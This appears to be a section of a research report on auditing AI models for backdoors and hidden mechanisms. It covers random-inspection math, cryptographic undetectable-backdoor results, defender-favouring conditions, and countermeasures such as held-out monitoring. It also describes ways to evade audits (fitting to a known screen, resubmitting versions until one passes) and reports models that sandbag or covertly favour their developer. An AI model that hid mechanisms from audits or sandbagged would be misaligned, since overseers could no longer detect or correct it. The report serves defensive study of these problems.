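Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game. An inspector can check $K$ of $N$ places. An opponent who knows the inspector's method, but not the result of any random draw, chooses one place to hide something. If the method always selects the same places, the opponent hides it in one of the others, and the inspector never finds it.

Suppose instead that the inspector checks place $i$ with probability $p_i$. These probabilities add up to $K$, so their average is $K/N$, and the smallest can't be above the average. The opponent will choose the place with the smallest probability. If a check recognizes what is hidden with probability $c$, the best detection rate that the inspector can guarantee is

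$$\max_{p}\,\min_i\; c\,p_i = \frac{cK}{N},$$

which the inspector achieves by giving every place the same chance.

Unless the auditor is sure of facing an opponent who knows the screen, it is far better to confirm all the candidates and add a random sample of discards. Taken literally, this result implies dropping the screen and choosing all 59,500 confirmations at random, but that would raise worst-case detection only from 4.5% to 5.4% and cut detection of ordinary mechanisms from 81.5% to 5.4%.

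A single audit has only a 4.5% chance of detecting the mechanism. If the mechanism stays in place through 50 releases and each release's audit draws a new sample, the chance of finding it at least once rises to about 90%, provided that misses at the confirmation stage are independent across audits. Even one audit can deter a trainer who would lose more than about 21 times as much from exposure as they would gain from the mechanism (0.955/0.045). Deterrence doesn't prevent mechanisms that arise by accident or from training pressure, because nobody is weighing the risk in those cases.

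The auditor should draw the sample only after the developer has handed over the final weights. A developer who knew the sample in advance could avoid it as easily as a fixed list.

### What cryptography rules out

Random re-tests help only if a direct test can detect the mechanism. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some backdoors, no practical test can detect the mechanism.

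A malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that an auditor who can only send inputs and see the answers has no efficient way to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the clean version. The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

If the auditor also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer built from random numbers. The trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing the resulting network from a clean one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

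If a test can't tell backdoored networks from clean ones, its sensitivity $S$ is practically equal to its false-positive rate $F$, and a flag leaves the odds of danger unchanged. A staged audit that runs in a practical amount of time can't tell them apart either, so adding stages wouldn't help.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove the limit on the auditor's computing power. For their networks, every possible test satisfies

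$$S - F \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ becomes small when the first layer compresses its input strongly. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, an audit that wrongly flagged 1% of clean networks could catch at most 6% of backdoored ones.

This newer result covers deep networks, but only if the first layer is a random matrix that training never changes and the later layers don't greatly stretch or shrink differences between inputs. The backdoor only lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. That could get something past a security filter, but it is far from a hidden routine that sabotages code.

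Bogdanov and colleagues also note that one of the 2022 constructions gives the key holder no real advantage, because others can manipulate the network more strongly without the key. They consider a 2024 extension to some language models far from practical. None of these theorems covers an ordinary language model trained in the usual way. The theorems rule out a guarantee that would hold for every kind of network, but are not evidence that current models contain undetectable backdoors.

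### When a defender can win

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center looked for conditions that favor the defender. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyze this game:

1. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
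4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which it is.

The defender can learn from random examples how the function normally behaves, predict its answer on the input in question, and compare the prediction with the actual answer. A rare trigger makes this easier, because the random examples will hardly ever include an altered answer. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about

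$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - C d\,\varepsilon\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of answers. If $C$ is 1 and $d$ is 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in a million escapes 0.1% of the time, while for one that affects one input in a thousand the defender can do no better than guess. Large networks are very flexible, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

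With realistic computing power, the defender still wins for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn, but loses for general circuits, assuming that a strong method of scrambling programs exists. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender can check an input in about the time the tree takes to give an answer, which is faster than learning the tree.

These conditions fit live monitoring better than an audit before release, because a monitor receives the input that sets off the backdoor. A real attacker can also choose the trigger, and Christiano and colleagues show that defense is impossible in general when the trigger isn't drawn at random.

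*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only poison the training data. If the rule that defines the trigger reached the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the model must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the model's weights and the same number of labeled examples can learn it the same way, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this.

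An attacker who wants cryptographic protection therefore needs more control over training, for example over the weights or the random numbers, so this threat comes more from insiders than from outsiders who only contribute data. But Kaneko's result covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor who suspects nothing won't have.

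### Countermeasures and what they cost

Screening with methods that fail in different ways leaves fewer mechanisms that all of them miss. In *AuditBench*, investigators with chat alone identified one model's skepticism toward AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, and adding sparse autoencoder features raised this to 8. For models that praised only Anthropic researchers, no tool for examining the model's internals helped, but having the model write the user's messages revealed the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Combining several versions of one method helps less. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that training against several probes at once was only marginally better than training against one.

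Adding methods also adds false alarms. In the sandbagging contest, training on a single correct answer restored both sandbagging models, including Cedar, to full performance. But it also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. A trainer who knows every method in use can still try to build a mechanism that all of them miss.

Random re-tests require many more confirmations, as the table shows. Even the 4.5% chance of detection is optimistic, because it depends on confirmation recognizing 90% of the mechanisms it tests, which won't happen if its prompts don't activate them. Choosing the prompts at random as well gives some protection. If one prompt set in ten activated the mechanism, the chance of detection would be 0.45% instead of zero.

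Withholding some tests from developers prevents them from fitting a model to those tests. Anthropic treats its monitoring and audits as a held-out test set. When monitoring or an audit reveals a problem, its researchers build a separate, simpler evaluation to develop a fix, and take the training data for the fix from a third source. This takes longer than training on the failures directly, and outsiders can't easily judge a test they haven't seen.

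Secrecy also protects an audit less once developers learn their audit results. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a model, each with a mechanism in a different place. Even if the audit finds 81% of such mechanisms, the chance that at least one version passes is 88%, assuming independent results. An auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts and count every failed version as evidence about the one that passes. It is also safer to assume that the methods will become known and to keep only the random draws and the reserved test cases secret.

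Companies have struggled to keep audit signals out of training, at least for written reasoning, which they also monitor. Anthropic reports that a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes similar accidents with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less informative, but couldn't rule out effects harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern.

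Random checks can catch such leaks if they are common. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the error that affected 8% of episodes. A sample of that size has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one affected episode. The chance is below 1% for an earlier error that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Redwood Research also suggests an automated check that changes only the reasoning in an episode and tests whether the reward changes.

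A developer that keeps these signals out of training also gives up a useful way to improve its model, since training against continually refitted probes made models less harmful. A developer could train against some probes and reserve others for the audit, but the reserved probes may also lose accuracy if they detect the same concept in the same way. The rule also doesn't prevent indirect influence, because Anthropic still fixes the problems its audits find, so the problems they miss remain.
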